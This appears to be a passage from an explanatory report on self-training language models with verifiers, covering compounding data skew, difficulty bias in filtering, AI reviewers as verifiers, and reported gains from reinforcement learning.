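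An imperfect checker can still let a skew in the data compound over rounds. If it accepts all correct answers in a familiar format but only 90% of those in an unusual one, ten rounds will turn an even split into 74% and 26%. Filtering for correct answers can also shift the mix of problems toward easy ones. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, 90% of the accepted solutions will be for easy problems unless the developer keeps equal numbers of each. A correctness check also doesn't detect hidden traits like those passed on by subliminal learning.

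Song and colleagues prove that an AI reviewer can adequately replace a person or a compiler as the verifier if its acceptance probabilities stay close to an outside reviewer's. If the outside reviewer accepts at least half of the programs for every task, and the AI's probabilities are always within five percentage points of the outside reviewer's, then the distribution of accepted data differs from the one the outside reviewer would produce by at most 10% of the total probability. The developer has to keep measuring the difference between the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities as the model changes.

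### Where self-training has improved models

Self-training with reliable checks is one of the main ways developers improve reasoning models. The reinforcement learning described in the last section is an example, since each updated model writes the next batch of solutions. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, it more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average mathematics score without a teacher, using only the correct answers to the problems as outside information. Unlike imitation of accepted answers, the training also pushed the model away from its failed solutions.

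Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which selected synthetic data improved other systems, and some in which it improved the generative models themselves. These successes are compatible with the results on collapse. The variety lost in sampling matters less when the aim is to solve problems rather than to reproduce the full range of human text, and selection that compounds over repeated training is useful if the filter selects for what the developer wants.

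The loop still needs some correct answers to select. If the problems are too hard for the model, as they were for Llama-3.1-8B without a teacher, the developer has to start with easier ones or add solutions from another source.
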